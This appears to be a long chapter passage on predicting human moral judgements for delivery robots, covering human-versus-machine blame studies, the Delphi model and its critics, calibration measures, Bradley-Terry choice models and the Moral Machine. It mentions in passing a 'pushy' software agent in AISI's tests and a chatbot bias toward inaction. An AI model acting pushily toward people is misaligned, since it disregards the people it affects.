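Designers cannot correct human data by assuming that people always want machines to save the most lives. According to Chen and Xie's review of earlier work, people tend to expect similar things of humans and robots when a death is a side effect, as on the mine train. When the agent must use the victim as a means of saving the others, people accept this more readily from a robot. The review also reports that Kneer and Viehoff (2025) found that people wanted AI agents to put fairness ahead of total welfare in allocating scarce resources more often than they wanted humans to. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people thought better of a robot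 that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident.

For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues ran over 80 randomised experiments comparing reactions to human and machine actions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) summarises their conclusion that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, a predictor trained on judgements of people will learn to accept excuses that people don't accept from machines. People might forgive a clumsy pedestrian who blocked Mark Chaney-Gay's scooter while trying to let him pass, but they would probably be less willing to excuse the Serve Robotics robot for the same reason.

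### When a human shares the controls

Many machines have a human supervisor, and people's judgements change when they know about the supervisor. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver meant to correct the first one's errors, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated both drivers on 100-point scales.

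When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, by 64 points in the first study, and it made little difference whether the driver was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants. The difference was only 3.6 points in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

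The fourth study presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article, and the difference was 10.7 points. The fifth used the same kind of article with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the difference was 2.6 points. This was still statistically detectable, but a predictor trained on the fourth study's smaller sample would have overestimated the difference by a factor of four.

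People also blamed the machine less when it shared control with a human. In the second study, the machine's blame score was 75.6 in a fully automated car, 59.5 when it was the main driver with a human as backup, and 48.5 when it was the backup. A delivery robot with a remote supervisor resembles the car with a human backup, so people may blame the robot less for the same driving if the description mentions the supervisor.

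These numbers are also an example of the three quantities being mixed, because in the first three studies Awad and colleagues combined ratings of blame with ratings of how far each driver caused the death. They also point out that people may blame a machine only in the way they would blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes, without thinking that anybody deserves punishment. They worry that juries will be too lenient towards manufacturers when a human also made a mistake, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to compensate.

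### Judgements that people attribute to AI

Machines can also state moral judgements, as when somebody asks a chatbot for advice. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) examined whether people can recognise such judgements and whether they agree with them. Thirty people and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave yes-or-no answers, with reasons, to 60 scenarios. These ranged from whether to delay buying a computer to whether to push somebody off a bridge to save five others. Another 230 participants, mostly in Britain, each read about 46 answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the decision and the reasons. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

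Participants guessed correctly 64 percent of the time with the older version of the model and 71 percent with the newer one, where chance would give 50. In the "personal" dilemmas, such as the one on the bridge, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones, although the difference was statistically significant only for the newer version. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, similarly found that 299 American adults who did not know the source rated the moral evaluations of a later model, GPT-4, above those of humans on qualities such as intelligence.

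But when Garcia and colleagues sorted the answers by who participants *thought* had written them, participants agreed less with those they attributed to AI. The gap, measured by Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores), was 0.67 for questions with no moral content, 0.31 for impersonal dilemmas such as diverting a runaway boxcar, and 0.50 for personal dilemmas. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

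The experiment cannot establish that suspecting an AI made people disagree with an answer, because participants formed that suspicion themselves. They may instead have suspected a machine because they found the answer obtuse. Long, typo-free answers made people suspect an AI, so if suspicion lowered agreement, people should have agreed less with those answers. The researchers found no such effect, which favours the reverse explanation, though an indirect effect might be too small to detect with 230 people. The study was also not preregistered, and the researchers warn that the results may not hold for newer models.

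Participants tended to disagree with justifications containing words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", which suggest weighing costs against benefits, and to agree with those that mentioned "murder". Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may expect AI to reason this way and judge its answers less favourably as a result. A simpler explanation is that these words cluster in the personal dilemmas, where most people reject the sacrifice whoever proposes it. The models were no more likely than the human participants to favour sacrificing one person for several.

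These experiments measured opinions about hypothetical cases rather than reactions to a machine that acts, and they provide little evidence about software agents in particular. None tested, for instance, whether people would judge a pushy human contributor more kindly than the agent in AISI's tests.

### Bias or a reasonable response?

A designer could regard the gap between judgements of machines and of people as prejudice, reasoning that a ramp is just as blocked by a machine as by a person, and so discount verdicts that change with the label on the agent. Alternatively, people may be responding sensibly to the fact that machines cannot be punished, feel shame or answer for themselves. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies in which people opposed letting machines make driving, legal, medical and military decisions, partly because machines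 lack a complete mind.

The second view explains some findings well. Chen and Xie note that people make allowances for humans in these dilemmas that they do not make for robots. A repairman with seconds to decide may panic, and people can allow for that, but a robot presumably doesn't panic. The robot's engineers had plenty of time to think before the train ran away, which is a good reason to hold them to a stricter standard.

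Lack of accountability explains other findings less well. If people disagreed with an AI mainly because it cannot be held to account, they should disagree least where there is nothing to account for. In the moral Turing test, they disagreed most on questions of that kind, such as when to buy a computer. Similarly, if people blame a car less for a crash because punishing a machine is pointless, they should blame its maker more than the car, since a company can be sued. Awad and colleagues describe the ratings for car and company as similar, though they did not formally analyse that comparison.

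Neither view explains everything, and an experiment could better distinguish them. Researchers could tell half the participants that the robot's maker must publish an explanation and compensate anyone the robot harms. A smaller gap in that group would suggest that accountability is the more likely cause, while an unchanged gap would make prejudice more plausible.

### Consequences for training data

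Even if the gap is prejudice, training the predictor on human acts, or on descriptions that conceal who acted, would make its predictions less accurate. Pedestrians who resent a robot for holding its ground will resent it whether or not they would forgive a man with a pram, and a model of their judgements should reflect that. Any discount for prejudice belongs in the rule for action, where an engineer has to defend it openly. Removing the gap from the data would hide the engineer's view of how people ought to judge in what is presented as a description of how they do judge.

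If people have good reason to judge machines differently from humans, judgements of human actors can mislead a designer about what the machine should do as well as about how people will react. The designer then needs to train the predictor on judgements of machines, based on descriptions that state who programmed and supervised them. The descriptions may also need to cover appearance, which Laakasuo (2021) examines as a possible influence by comparing how people judge the same moral choices made by humans and by robots of varying uncanniness.

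The dataset should record, for each verdict, who acted, which question the participant answered and which party they were judging. Designers can then show matched human and machine versions of a scenario to different people and measure the gap between their judgements directly. If about 70 percent of people approve of an act, a survey needs roughly 1,300 participants per version for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Surveying that many people for every scenario would be expensive, so designers would have to pool similar scenarios and reuse judgements of human actors only for the kinds of act where the gap proved small.

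The measurements may also become outdated. Awad and colleagues wondered whether people would judge machines differently after getting used to dealing with them. Their participants answered in 2017, before robotaxis were common in any city.

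## Learning from the judgements people state in words

The simplest way to teach a model what people consider wrong is to ask people and train the model on their answers. The best-known attempt is Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors typed a short description of an act, and Delphi returned a verdict such as "it's rude". The public sent it more than four million queries. The problems that Delphi's makers and critics found can affect any predictor built from stated judgements, including one that uses today's much better language models.

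### How Delphi learned

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe building Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from five existing datasets of judgements by crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online). Social Chemistry, by far the largest, draws everyday situations from the Dear Abby advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums, one of which is "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels. Crowdworkers read each situation and wrote rules of thumb about it, for example that running the blender at 5 a.m. is rude. Each rule contains an act and a judgement, so Jiang and colleagues could use the act as a question and the judgement as its answer.

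The other sources were smaller. ETHICS supplied short scenarios chosen to be uncontroversial. Moral Stories supplied pairs of actions, one moral and one immoral, that crowdworkers had written for the same situation. The Social Bias Inference Corpus supplied social media posts labelled for offensiveness, and the researchers turned the posts into acts of the form "saying that...". Scruples supplied about 28,000 comparisons between two acts, which the researchers treated as a side task.

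The Norm Bank contains 1.7 million examples, but far fewer independent verdicts. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules of thumb, which Jiang and colleagues expanded into about 1.45 million examples, or roughly five per rule. They turned statements into questions, added the original situation as context and varied the grammar. They also reversed judgements automatically. For example, they paired "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" with a second statement calling it rude, to which the correct reply was "no, it is kind". The labels in Moral Stories are not independent verdicts either, because an action is labelled bad if a crowdworker set out to write a bad one.

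Training had three stages. Google first trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on a large body of text. Other researchers then trained T5 on questions about everyday common sense, producing a model called UNICORN. Moral verdicts often depend on such knowledge. For example, it is easy to judge whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin, but only if you know about live wires. Finally, Jiang and colleagues trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours.

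Delphi takes a description and outputs a class and a short phrase. The class is positive, negative or "discretionary" (up to the individual). Extra context can change both outputs. For example, Delphi's output for ignoring a friend's phone call changed from rude to acceptable when the description included a fight with that friend. In the notation *P(v | s, a, g)*, the text supplies the situation *s* and the act *a*, while the group *g* is whoever happened to label the data. Delphi gives only one verdict and doesn't estimate how many people would disagree.

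### What the 92.8 percent measures

Delphi's headline result is 92.8 percent accuracy on unseen examples, against 60.2 percent for GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. The two figures appear to come from different tests. Delphi's 92.8 is the average of 91.2 and 94.3, the percentages of its written answers that crowdworkers accepted in two formats. GPT-3's 60.2 is the average of 52.3 and 68.1, its scores for choosing between two labels. Delphi's test was lenient because the crowdworkers were judging whether its answers were plausible, and someone who would have called an act "okay" might still accept "it's rude" as plausible.

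A fairer comparison uses the same test for both models. The scores below are the percentages of labels each model got right. "Free-form" examples describe an act, and "yes/no" examples state a judgement that the model must accept or reject.

| Model | Free-form, three classes | Free-form, negative or not | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4 | 93.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-3 with 30 examples | 49.9 | 68.9 | 82.2 |
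| GPT-3 with no examples | 41.7 | 52.3 | 68.1 |
| Always choosing the commonest label | 40.6 | 66.1 | 50.0 |

On the same test, Delphi's lead over GPT-3 is even larger than the headline result. But GPT-3 with no examples was worse at identifying negative acts than a program that always gave the most common label, so it was probably not doing the task the researchers intended. It improved a good deal when given 30 examples, whereas Delphi had trained on 1.4 million. The yes/no format was also easy, because many of the false statements were mechanical reversals of true ones.

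Delphi's accuracy drops to 80.4 percent when it must separate "good" from "up to you". That may be acceptable for a delivery robot, which mainly needs to predict which acts people would condemn. A bigger concern for the robot's designers is that the training and test examples are similar because they came from the same sources. Accuracy on held-out sentences about roommates and weddings is weak evidence that Delphi can predict people's judgements in situations involving kerb ramps.

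Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations, adding and changing context to see whether Delphi's verdict changed appropriately. Delphi got 88.7 percent right, 13.3 percentage points more than GPT-3 given three examples. The lead they report, 16.1 points, is over GPT-3 given 30 examples, which scored lower.

Delphi made some bizarre errors. It said practising the drums was okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It correctly condemned genocide but accepted it "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes similar behaviour with sums of money. Delphi judged that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, but that spending $15 billion was wasteful. Within days of the launch, visitors had got the demo to give offensive answers, and the institute added a disclaimer and then terms that users had to accept.

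Delphi also struggled with potentially unlawful acts, such as traffic offences, according to the researchers quoted in Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. They wrote that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, though an emergency might. A driverless car that had to predict such judgements would need to get both cases right.

### What the journal version changed

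Four years later, Delphi's makers published a revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). It repeats the 92.8 percent figure and still calls the Norm Bank a textbook, but it defines Delphi's target more narrowly. The earlier abstract described teaching machines "moral sense", while the new one calls Delphi a system trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants. The paper also reports that the training judgements came mainly from educated, white American crowdworkers.

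The journal version also compares Delphi with newer models. Without examples, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4 percent and GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that large-scale training and general alignment (the further training that makes a chatbot helpful and inoffensive) don't fully equip a model to predict human moral judgement. However, Delphi was trained on the test's format and on judgements from the same pools of annotators. GPT-4 might have matched or beaten Delphi with the same training, so the comparison shows only that specialised training helps.

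The paper's results on how much specialised training a model needs are encouraging. A model trained on 0.1 percent of the data, or about 1,400 examples, reached 86.9 percent accuracy, compared with 93.2 percent when trained on the full set. A robotics company could afford to collect 1,400 judgements about pavements, although it might need many more to get the contested cases right.

The revised paper examines the 259 hand-written situations in more detail. When extra context made people judge an act more or less harshly, Delphi's output always moved in the same direction, but agreement fell to 74.5 percent when the size of the change also counted. This matters for any robot that must compare similar acts, because knowing that people would prefer it to reverse is less useful without knowing how strong that preference is.

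The main technical addition is a hybrid system that combines Delphi with explicit rules. It breaks an act such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts, and gets a verdict on each part from Delphi and from ten moral principles, one of which forbids killing. A solver then looks for the final judgement that contradicts as few of these verdicts as possible. This should help the system judge cases such as genocide that creates jobs. The principles are meant to correct prejudices in the data as well as mistakes, which are two different aims. If crowdworkers really held a prejudice, removing it would make Delphi worse at predicting their judgements, even if it made Delphi a better guide to action.

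### The objections of Talat and colleagues

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) responded to the first version of the Delphi paper by criticising its data, the claim that Delphi only describes morality, and the practice of averaging judgements.

They pointed out that many of the verdicts in the data are not moral ones. Delphi's verdict that it is bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy is medical advice, and its verdict that Mormons should not drink coffee is a rule of their church. The material also comes from a narrow set of people. The Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" supplied all or much of the text behind three of the five datasets, and Reddit users are younger and more often male than the general population. The annotators whose demographics were recorded were overwhelmingly white and in the United States. The original paper nevertheless repeatedly described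 its data as diverse.

Jiang and colleagues later conceded most of the point about annotators, as their description of the crowdworkers shows. But they defended mixing moral verdicts with judgements about social conventions, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between the two. A designer might also welcome the mixture, because an operator would want to predict complaints about manners, such as those from people who found Santa Monica's robots brusque. But the dataset needs a separate label for manners, because people will want different things done about a robot they find rude than about one they find dangerous.

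The dispute over whether Delphi's output is descriptive or prescriptive is harder to settle. Talat and colleagues argue that moral judgements are claims about how people ought to act, so a machine that produces them is prescriptive, whatever its makers intended. Jiang and colleagues replied in their revised text that Delphi was meant to produce only descriptive claims, such as "people think abandoning babies is bad".

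Delphi's answers were worded as normative claims, such as "it's bad", with no mention of whose judgement this was. An answer such as "most of the crowdworkers in our sample would call this bad" would have been clearly descriptive, and a user who disagreed with the judgement could still have accepted it as a fact about crowdworkers. Rewording the output doesn't help once a machine acts on it. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the most morally acceptable continuation of a story, so its predictions served as a standard. Talat's team is right that in that setting somebody has made a normative choice and needs to take responsibility for it.

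Talat and colleagues begin their objection to averaging with a famous contest in which the average of many guesses came very close to the true weight of an ox. They argue that no scale could show whether the average answer to a moral question is right. Whether a majority's opinion deserves any authority is a separate issue from prediction. Averaging is a problem for prediction because it discards information. If two annotators call an act wrong and one calls it fine, a majority vote records "wrong", just as it would if all three had called it wrong. Talat and colleagues accept that a well-trained model might produce the same kind of distribution of verdicts as a poll of the same population, but they object to treating this as anything more than a copy of that population's views.

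Jiang and colleagues had begun to move in this direction with Delphi+, an improved version of Delphi trained on a further 200,000 answers to the public's queries. When annotators disagreed on a query, the researchers kept the differing answers in the training data.

Talat's team also doubted that a text snippet gives people enough to judge from. They cited an experiment in which people made different choices in a moral dilemma when they acted in virtual reality than when they read about it. A pedestrian facing a real robot may likewise react differently from a crowdworker reading about one.

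### Probing what Delphi had learned

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi with questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook. They could reach the model only through its website, so they treated it as a black box. People answer these questionnaires on rating scales, but Delphi's class output had only three values, so for many of the statements the researchers wrote ten differently worded prompts and added up the results.

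Delphi's answers ranked personal autonomy above religious and communal duties, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. They agreed with every statement that all people's welfare counts equally, and with none that allowed harming someone for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues say this profile resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably wrote most of the labels, and argue that Delphi therefore can't represent American opinion in general. An early version classed abortion as murder and a later one classed it as acceptable, but in a 2021 poll 39 percent of Americans said it should be illegal in all or most cases.

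This result is rather favourable to Delphi as a test of prediction, because the model learned the outlook of the people who supplied its data. The mistake was to describe those people as representative of a whole country. In the introduction to their revised text, Jiang and colleagues cite the probing study as a sign of Delphi's impact rather than disputing it. In the journal version, they say that the model reflects a subset of the American population.

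The researchers found that Delphi predicted people's judgements poorly on short stories that psychologists had already tested. In one set, 330 people had read about odd but harmless acts, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad, and rated their wrongness at 0.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi judged 11 of the 16 acts wrong. Another set described disgusting acts that hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. People who base their morality on autonomy and harm tend to tolerate these acts, and Fraser and colleagues expected Delphi to do the same, but it condemned all five. A pavement robot with this tendency would predict that people find an act wrong when they only find it strange, and much of what delivery robots do still looks strange.

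Delphi's answers were also inconsistent. It rejected both the statement that an act can never be wrong if it conforms to tradition and the statement that such an act may be wrong. Its questionnaire answers ruled out all harm for the greater good, but it approved of switching a runaway streetcar to kill one worker instead of five. People are inconsistent too, so a good predictor should reproduce the contradictions in their judgements without adding others.

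### General language models as predictors

A designer today would probably start by asking a general language model how people would rate an act. This takes much less work than building a Norm Bank, and the results can look excellent. In *Scientific Reports*, Grizzard and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT's moral ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The ratings correlated highly but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations.

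Both findings can be true because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose people rate five acts by a robot on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely fine), and the average ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model predicts 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 7. The usual measure, Pearson's correlation, is

*r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]*

where *hᵢ* is the human average for act *i*, *pᵢ* is the prediction, and *h̄* and *p̄* are the averages over all the acts. The top of the fraction is 15 and the bottom is the square root of 10 × 22.5, which is also 15, so the correlation is a perfect 1. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between prediction and rating, is

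*(1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.6*

The model ranks the acts in the right order, but each judgement it predicts is more extreme than the one people gave. The average signed error is still zero, because the model rates bad acts too low and good acts too high by the same amount.

These errors matter once a robot uses fixed thresholds. Suppose it rules out any act that people would rate below 2.75, and acts without calling a supervisor if the rating would exceed 5.25. The act that people rate at 3 gets a prediction of 2.5, so the robot wrongly rules it out. The act that people rate at 5 gets a prediction of 5.5, so the robot acts when it should have called a supervisor.

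In this example, every prediction equals 1.5 times the human rating minus 2, so a designer with a few human ratings can work out the formula and reverse it. Such a correction fails when the gap between prediction and rating varies across situations without a pattern, so a designer needs the error for each kind of act as well as for the whole test. With 940 raters, even fairly small gaps can be statistically significant, so Grizzard and colleagues' count of 52 shows that disagreement was widespread but not how large it was.

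Correlation can also overstate how well a model predicts human judgements. Half the acts in a test might be cruel, with human ratings averaging 2, and half kind, with ratings averaging 6. Within each half, the human ratings might have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.5. A model that distinguishes cruel from kind but guesses at random within each half, with the same average and spread as the human ratings, would have a correlation of 4 / 4.25, or about 0.94. It would be useless to a robot deciding between reversing to a driveway and waiting at the kerb, because people would put both acts in the same half. A test for such a robot should consist of the choices it faces.

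### Calibration over a distribution of answers

Average ratings also hide disagreement, so a predictor should say what share of people would give each verdict. It is calibrated if those shares match what people say. More exactly, take all the cases for which the predictor gives the same distribution *q*. For each verdict *v*, the average share of people who give that verdict in those cases should equal the share predicted:

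*E[P(v | s, a, g) | q] = q(v)*

If the predictor assigns 30 percent to "wrong" and 70 percent to "permissible" for each of a hundred acts, then on average 30 percent of people should call those acts wrong.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a lazy predictor can meet it. Suppose half of a robot's possible acts strike nobody as wrong and the other half strike 60 percent of people as wrong. A model that answers "30 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated and can't tell the acts apart. Designers therefore also need a measure of the error on each act, such as

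*D = ½ Σ |q(v) − P(v | s, a, g)|*

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. *D* is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for one that puts all its weight on verdicts nobody gives.

If 70 percent of people call an act permissible and 30 percent call it wrong, a model that predicts exactly that split has a *D* of 0, and one that predicts 95 and 5 percent has a *D* of 0.25. An accuracy score like Delphi's would rate the two models equally, because both give the majority's answer, "permissible", as the most likely verdict. But if a robot held back whenever at least a fifth of people would object, it would hold back using the first model's prediction and go ahead using the second's.

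A logarithmic score also separates the two models, and it can be computed from one person's answer at a time. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that answer. Over many people, the average penalty is 0.61 for the accurate model and 0.93 for the overconfident one. The true distribution has the lowest average penalty of any forecast, so training on this score does not reward exaggeration.

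Delphi's evaluation had three crowdworkers judge each answer, which is too few to measure how people's judgements divide, because three people can produce only four shares: none, a third, two thirds and all. A survey needs about 320 people per act to estimate a share of 30 percent to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Designers can check calibration with fewer answers per act if they pool many acts, but they can't then tell which acts the model gets wrong.

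### A verdict and a forecast of verdicts

Asking a chatbot whether it is wrong for the robot to wait on the ramp is different from asking it what share of wheelchair users in this city would say it is wrong. The chatbot's answer to the first question depends on how its developer trained it to talk about morality. Its answer to the second is a forecast, which a survey can check. A model may give a cautious or idealistic verdict of its own and still forecast quite accurately that most people would be harsher.

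To predict how a group's moral judgements divide, it makes more sense to name the group and ask the model for the percentages than to ask for a verdict many times and count the answers. A model that returns "permissible" in 100 out of 100 attempts has not shown that everyone would agree. The variation between attempts depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, so it doesn't reliably measure disagreement among people. Dillion and colleagues (June 2026) report prompts that recover the distribution of people's answers and reduce sensitivity to wording. If that holds for unfamiliar acts, prompting could replace some of the specialised training that Delphi needed.

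Language models asked to imitate people's moral decisions don't always answer as people do. Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 to emulate people's decisions in moral dilemmas or to advise on them. In the first study, which compared the models' answers with those of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, the models had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. In a later study, most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no", so they reversed their advice when the researchers reworded the question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no".

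Cheung and colleagues compared language models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced the biases to that training. The models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. But the bias towards inaction is a particular risk for pavement robots, because their easiest option is always to stop. A predictor that overestimated approval of inaction would have made the robot on Ackerman's ramp more likely to stay where it was.

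Asking each question both ways can cancel a model's bias towards "no". Suppose 60 percent of people think that a robot should move, and the model underestimates every "yes" share by 20 percentage points. It predicts that 40 percent would say the robot should move. It also predicts that 20 percent, instead of 40, would say the robot should stay, which implies 80 percent for moving. The average of 40 and 80 is the correct 60. Asking both ways doesn't cancel a bias towards inaction, because that bias makes staying look better however the question is worded. Detecting it requires comparing the model's predictions with real people's answers.

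A predictor should reproduce the shifts that wording causes in people's judgements and add none of its own. Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3 percent of statements that some group of people "have" a human right, but with 0.2 percent when the statements said that the group "should have" it. Jiang and colleagues read "have" as a claim about the world as it is, and many people would too. People also respond to details that seem irrelevant, such as Chen and Xie's mention of the engineers behind a repair robot. Designers can check whether a model's shifts match people's by giving several wordings to both the model and separate groups of people, and comparing how the answers change.

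### Contamination by published tests

Language models are trained on large collections of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a test's scenarios and people's ratings of them, a model can score well by recalling the answers, which researchers call contamination. Tests of moral judgement are especially exposed to it because psychologists reuse the same stories for years and publish the results. The runaway streetcar, for example, is one of the most discussed scenarios in philosophy. Social Chemistry drew on public Reddit threads in which people had already written their verdicts, so a later model may have been trained on the arguments behind the test items even if its training data never included the dataset itself.

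Contamination, where a model has seen test material during training, normally raises its score. High agreement with people on a famous dilemma is therefore weak evidence that the model can handle a new one. Poor agreement is more informative, because the model failed despite any such help. GPT-4's score of 79.5 percent on the Norm Bank is hard to interpret because its training may have included some of the source material, which would raise the score, but it received no examples of the format, which would lower it.

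Researchers can look for contamination by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as names or the order of events, and checking whether the predictions get worse. They can also change a detail that should matter and see whether the model still gives the published answer. Neither check is conclusive, because a model may learn the general pattern of a published story and apply it to every variation. It is safest to write new scenarios after the model's training has ended and keep people's ratings offline until the model has made its predictions.

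A maker of delivery robots is well placed to create new test items, because few people have published ratings of what robots do on pavements and its own fleet has new encounters with people every week. Each encounter could become a test item, provided that the company asks people to judge ordinary encounters as well as those that led to complaints.

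## Learning from choices between two options

When people rate a robot's behaviour on a scale, one person's 4 out of 7 may mean the same as another's 6. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because people only choose the better of two acts or outcomes. They also resemble a robot's decision on a narrow pavement, where it has to act and its designers want to know which option people would mind least. Researchers have collected such choices about fatal crashes, ordinary driving and donated kidneys. The choices are easy to collect and model, but they leave out part of what people think, most obviously when somebody would reject both options.

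### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to turn such choices into predictions is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score *s* and estimates the chance that a person prefers option 1 to option 2 as

*P(1 over 2) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))*

where exp(*s*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *s*. Suppose a robot can reverse to a driveway, wait where it is or creep forward, and these options have scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0. The exponentials are about 9, 3 and 1. The model therefore predicts that 75 percent of people would prefer reversing to waiting, 75 percent would prefer waiting to creeping, and 90 percent would prefer reversing to creeping.

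A computer learns the scores by adjusting them until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the votes people cast. If 30 people preferred reversing to waiting, 10 preferred waiting, and there were no other votes, the two scores would differ by the natural logarithm of 30/10, which is about 1.1. With votes on many pairs, the scores are a compromise between the results for different pairs. Ten options make 45 possible pairs but need only ten scores, so the model can predict the result for pairs that nobody has compared.

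The model has to assume that odds multiply. If the odds are 3 to 1 for reversing over waiting and 3 to 1 for waiting over creeping, they must be 9 to 1 for reversing over creeping. Real votes may not follow this rule. A majority might even prefer reversing to waiting, waiting to creeping, and creeping to reversing, which no set of scores can reproduce.

A robot will also meet situations that nobody has voted on, so designers often calculate the scores from features of the options. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, use this version for patients who need a kidney:

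*log[P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = β₁(a₁ − b₁) + β₂(a₂ − b₂) + ...*

Here *a₁* and *b₁* are the two patients' values on one feature, such as the years of life each would gain, and *β₁* is the weight a person places on it. A big enough advantage on one feature can make up for a disadvantage on another. The driving and kidney studies help test whether people judge this way.

The model has two gaps that matter for predicting moral judgements. First, its scores have no zero point, because adding 10 to all of them changes no prediction. The highest-scoring option may therefore be one that almost everyone calls wrong, and a designer who wants to rule out such acts has to ask people separately whether each option is wrong. Second, a prediction of 75 percent is ambiguous. It could mean that three quarters of people always prefer reversing, or that everyone prefers it three times out of four.

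### Crash dilemmas

The best-known collection of pairwise moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. Visitors saw two pictures of a driverless car in an emergency, one in which it stayed on course and one in which it swerved. Different victims died in each, and visitors picked the outcome they preferred.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six characteristics of the victims twice each: age, sex, fitness, social status, number, and whether they were humans or pets. Three other factors also varied, making nine in total: whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether sparing someone meant swerving. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. They tended to spare humans over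 pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences differed between countries.

The researchers measured each preference by how much changing one factor changed a group's chance of being spared, on average. Suppose participants spare a group in 70 percent of dilemmas when its members are young and in 30 percent when they are elderly. The effect of youth is then 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Since the other factors vary independently of age, their effects average out.

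Like other averages, this measure hides disagreement, since an effect of zero could mean either indifference or an even split. The dilemmas also gave people no way to say that a car should ignore sex or social status, so participants who believed this still had to pick a victim.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested how close language models come to these results, using 75 configurations of models with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters. Standard models judged 10,000 generated dilemmas, and slower ones that reason at length before answering judged 5,000. Takemoto calculated the nine effects for each model and measured its distance from the human results as

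*D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + ... + (m₉ − h₉)²]*

where *m* is the model's effect for a factor and *h* is the human one. The distance shrank as models grew, roughly in proportion to *S*^(−0.10), where *S* is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger was therefore about 21 percent closer to the human results, since 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models.

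Reasoning at length also helped, mostly in small models. In Takemoto's fitted equation, reasoning models with 1 billion parameters are about 30 percent closer to human judgements than standard models of the same size, but those with 100 billion are only about 9 percent closer.

It is less clear what the larger models have learned. Takemoto argues that they can't have memorised the dilemmas, because the nine factors combine in too many ways. But training data could still contaminate the results, because a model could apply the main published findings (spare humans, larger groups and the young) to all 10,000 cases. If larger models retain more of their training data, recall of a famous study could produce much the same trend. Takemoto also notes that nobody has established how far a shorter distance corresponds to better moral judgement in practice.

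Julian De Freitas and colleagues object that the dilemmas are rare and unrealistic. A driver almost never knows that exactly two outcomes are possible and that each will kill particular people. A car that has time to work out who is young and who is a doctor probably has time to brake, and its cameras could not identify a doctor anyway. On this view, engineers who study the dilemmas are preparing for a situation that their cars will hardly ever face and could not recognise.

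Defenders of stark dilemmas can reply that an experiment does not have to be realistic to be informative. Physicists learn about gravity by dropping objects in a vacuum, and a dilemma can likewise isolate the effect of age. Defenders can add that ordinary driving also distributes risk. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room comes closer to oncoming traffic, and a fleet makes that trade-off many thousands of times a day.

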